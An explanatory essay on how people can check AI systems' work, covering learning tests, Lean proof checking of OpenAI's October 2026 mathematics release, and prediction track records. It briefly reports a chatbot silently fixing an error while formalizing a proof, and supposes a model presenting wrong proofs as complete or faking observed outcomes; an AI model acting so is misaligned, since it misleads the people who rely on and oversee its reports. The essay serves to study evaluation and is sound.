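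Matching AlphaZero's moves is a reasonable goal because its results against other players show that it is stronger than any grandmaster. Schut and colleagues point out that people can evaluate knowledge more easily in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine. If doctors studied an AI system's readings of scans and were scored on how closely they matched it, they could score higher by learning its mistakes. The test would have to use scans for which a biopsy or other independent evidence had settled the diagnosis.

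### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can test a result without needing a stronger player for comparison. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, largely the work of the unreleased model that had produced its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, and that many of the proofs come with a version in Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

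A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. The checker verifies that every step follows from the definitions, accepted axioms and earlier results, so a proof with one bad step among hundreds fails even if no human opponent could have found the error. An authoritative tone or a reassuring summary has no effect on the check. A reader still has to make sure that the author hasn't added extra assumptions or used Lean's command for skipping an unproved step.

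The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may not mean the same thing as the prose. Suppose someone claims that a company's revenue minus its costs is never negative. This is false, but Lean has a type of number that starts at zero, and it defines 2 − 3 as 0 for that type. If the author writes revenue and costs as numbers of this type, the checker will correctly accept a one-line proof of the statement, even though the company can lose money.

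Somebody therefore has to read the definitions and the statement and decide whether they express the original claim, which can take much less work than checking the proof. The best-known result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The 199-page paper shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which makes a misleading definition unlikely. An outsider has also repeated the check.

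Most problems have attracted less attention. When Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements generally matched the original problems.

Much can depend on this comparison, as OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof shows. A committee of physicists kept the 1,147 pages private until November. Peter Woit of Columbia University writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in the prose. He objects to OpenAI's description of one part as proving the existence of a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. He says the construction has nothing to do with that model because it has no Higgs field, which is an essential part of the model. Woit is a harsh critic writing after a quick look, and the assessments of that part are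 far from complete. But a proof checker can't settle the dispute, because it is about what the theorem means for physics.

### When the prose and the formal proof differ

Even when a formal statement is correct, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a faulty factorisation of x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was sound.

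They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. This result covers all possible texts, so it may still be possible to check a particular paper. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to compare one lemma of the Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code, it took under four minutes to find the mismatch in the number of derivatives. Finding one mismatch is much easier than showing that none remain, but a developer could run such comparisons before publishing. Anders Hansen, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

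The checker also doesn't test whether a proof is original. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI release, from August, in which every result came with a formal proof. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts thought two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

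### The results without a formal proof

More than half of the main results in the October release had no complete Lean proof, so people still had to check them by reading. OpenAI warned that some of these could contain problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company promised to correct errors quickly and keep earlier versions public.

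Experts found errors almost at once. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one manuscript, but the other two used a construction that depended on it. By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. These 17 cases don't give an error rate, since nobody had read most of the manuscripts closely by then.

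Errors can spread further because the papers build on one another. One 62-page manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a referee who found no fault in the manuscript would still not have known whether the theorem was true.

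The review was still incomplete at the end of November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) again reported that about 42% of the results had been formalized. By then, some papers had received corrections for errors that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. As of early October, the independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

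A reader who accepts only results with a Lean proof will almost never accept a false formal statement, but must set aside many results that are probably true. This policy is good for someone who wants to build on a theorem but too strict for a mathematician deciding which papers deserve attention.

### Verified without being understood

Even a verified proof may teach its readers very little. A program can confirm thousands of small deductions without anyone learning which steps contain the new idea or whether that idea would work on other problems, and mathematicians want to know both.

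In an essay that appeared in Superinteressante as *“Matematicalipse”?*, Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI said its model had solved, but couldn't understand the paper. He told her he would have thrown it away if it had come to him as a journal editor. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

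OpenAI has promised clearer writing in future releases and plans to fund workshops on major results. People also edited the zeta paper to make it more readable. Better prose should help, but readers would then rely on a text that the checker never examined.

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. The zeta result removes the need for an unproved assumption in many other theorems, and at least one follow-up paper has already appeared. Researchers could test whether the proof also taught mathematicians something by using the same method as with the grandmasters. Mathematicians would solve related problems before and after studying the proof, and researchers would compare their results with those of others who had seen only the theorem.

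### A record of correct predictions

Few practical questions can be stated formally enough for a program to check, but people can sometimes wait and check an answer against the outcome. Hindustan Times notes that many physicists assume Yang–Mills theory is sound because its predictions match measurements, and care little whether anyone has proved that it exists mathematically. A person who can't follow a system's reasoning can likewise judge its answers by whether they match what happens.

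Suppose a hospital's AI system predicts which patients will have to return within 30 days, and 900 of its first 1,000 predictions are right. If future patients are similar, the hospital can expect an accuracy between about 88% and 92%, even if it doesn't understand any of the predictions.

The same record doesn't show whether the system's explanations are faithful. The system might often give poor kidney function as its reason when its predictions depend on which ward the patient was in, while another system makes identical predictions and gives the ward as its reason. Both have the same record, so the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about which system explains itself faithfully. Simulatability tests would be more useful because they compare an explanation with the system's behaviour on changed cases.

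The difference matters once the hospital reorganises its wards. The earlier record may no longer apply, and people could have foreseen this only from the faithful explanation. Ptolemy's astronomy had a similar weakness. Astronomers used it for more than a thousand years because it predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, but its account of why they moved was wrong, so it would have been a poor guide to sending a spacecraft to Mars.

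A record is also misleading if it leaves out failures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published results on 372, or roughly 9%. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. For someone deciding whether to trust the next proof, the most useful figure would be how often the model presents a wrong proof as complete. If it usually gives up when it can't find a correct proof, its low success rate is no reason to distrust the proofs it offers. If it often presents wrong proofs as complete and OpenAI then filters them out, readers should know that. Outsiders can't tell from the published results which of these is happening.

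### Outcomes that come too late, or never

Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful for judging an AI system's advice. If a system advised a 40-year-old to start taking a drug meant to prevent dementia, it would take decades to find out whether the advice was good, and by then the developer would have replaced the system many times. Doctors could measure something sooner, such as the level of a protein in the blood, but the system's record would then show how well it predicts the protein level rather than dementia.

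With rare disasters, even a long record contains little information. Suppose a plant has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. It has about a 95% chance of running for 50 years without one. A plant that is ten times as dangerous still has about a 60% chance:

0.999⁵⁰ / 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951 / 0.605 ≈ 1.57

Someone who initially thought the two levels of danger were equally likely would put only a 61% probability on the plant being the safer kind after 50 safe years. If an AI system had approved the plant's design, those safe years would be equally weak evidence that its approval was justified.

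Other outcomes are impossible to observe. When a patient recovers after an operation that an AI system recommended, nobody sees what would have happened without the operation. A randomised trial can show whether following the system's advice helps patients on average, but not whether the advice was right for this patient. A prediction can also change the outcome, as when a warning that a bank will fail leads a government to rescue it.

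A capable enough system might also fake the outcome, as in the thought experiment where a diamond is stolen from a vault and a picture of it hides the theft from the camera.

### What each test certifies

Each of these tests answers a different question about a system's work, so passing one doesn't replace another.

| Test | What passing it certifies | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
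| People solve new problems after studying the system's work | The material was useful to those people | Reliable answers to the new problems, and a comparison group | Whether they learned the reasons the system actually used |
| A program checks a formal proof | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | Someone to confirm that the statement matches the claim | Whether the written proof is right, and whether anyone understands it |
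| People compare predictions with outcomes | How often the answers are right on questions of this kind | Outcomes that arrive in time and that the system can't fake | Whether the explanations are faithful, and how the system will do on new kinds of question |

The choice of test depends on what someone needs. An engineer who wants to rely on a theorem needs the formal check. A surgeon who will sometimes operate without the system benefits more from learning something from it. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the system mostly needs its track record.

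Combining the tests can also fill some of the gaps each one leaves. If doctors who have studied a system's decisions become better at diagnosing new patients on their own, they have probably learned something true about the disease, even if the system had other reasons for its answers. If the system also has a good record on similar patients, a hospital has grounds for taking its advice when the doctors can't follow its reasoning. But a patient with a very rare condition may have no similar cases for doctors to learn from and no record to consult. There is no theorem to check either, so the doctor has to judge the recommendation largely by the system's explanation.
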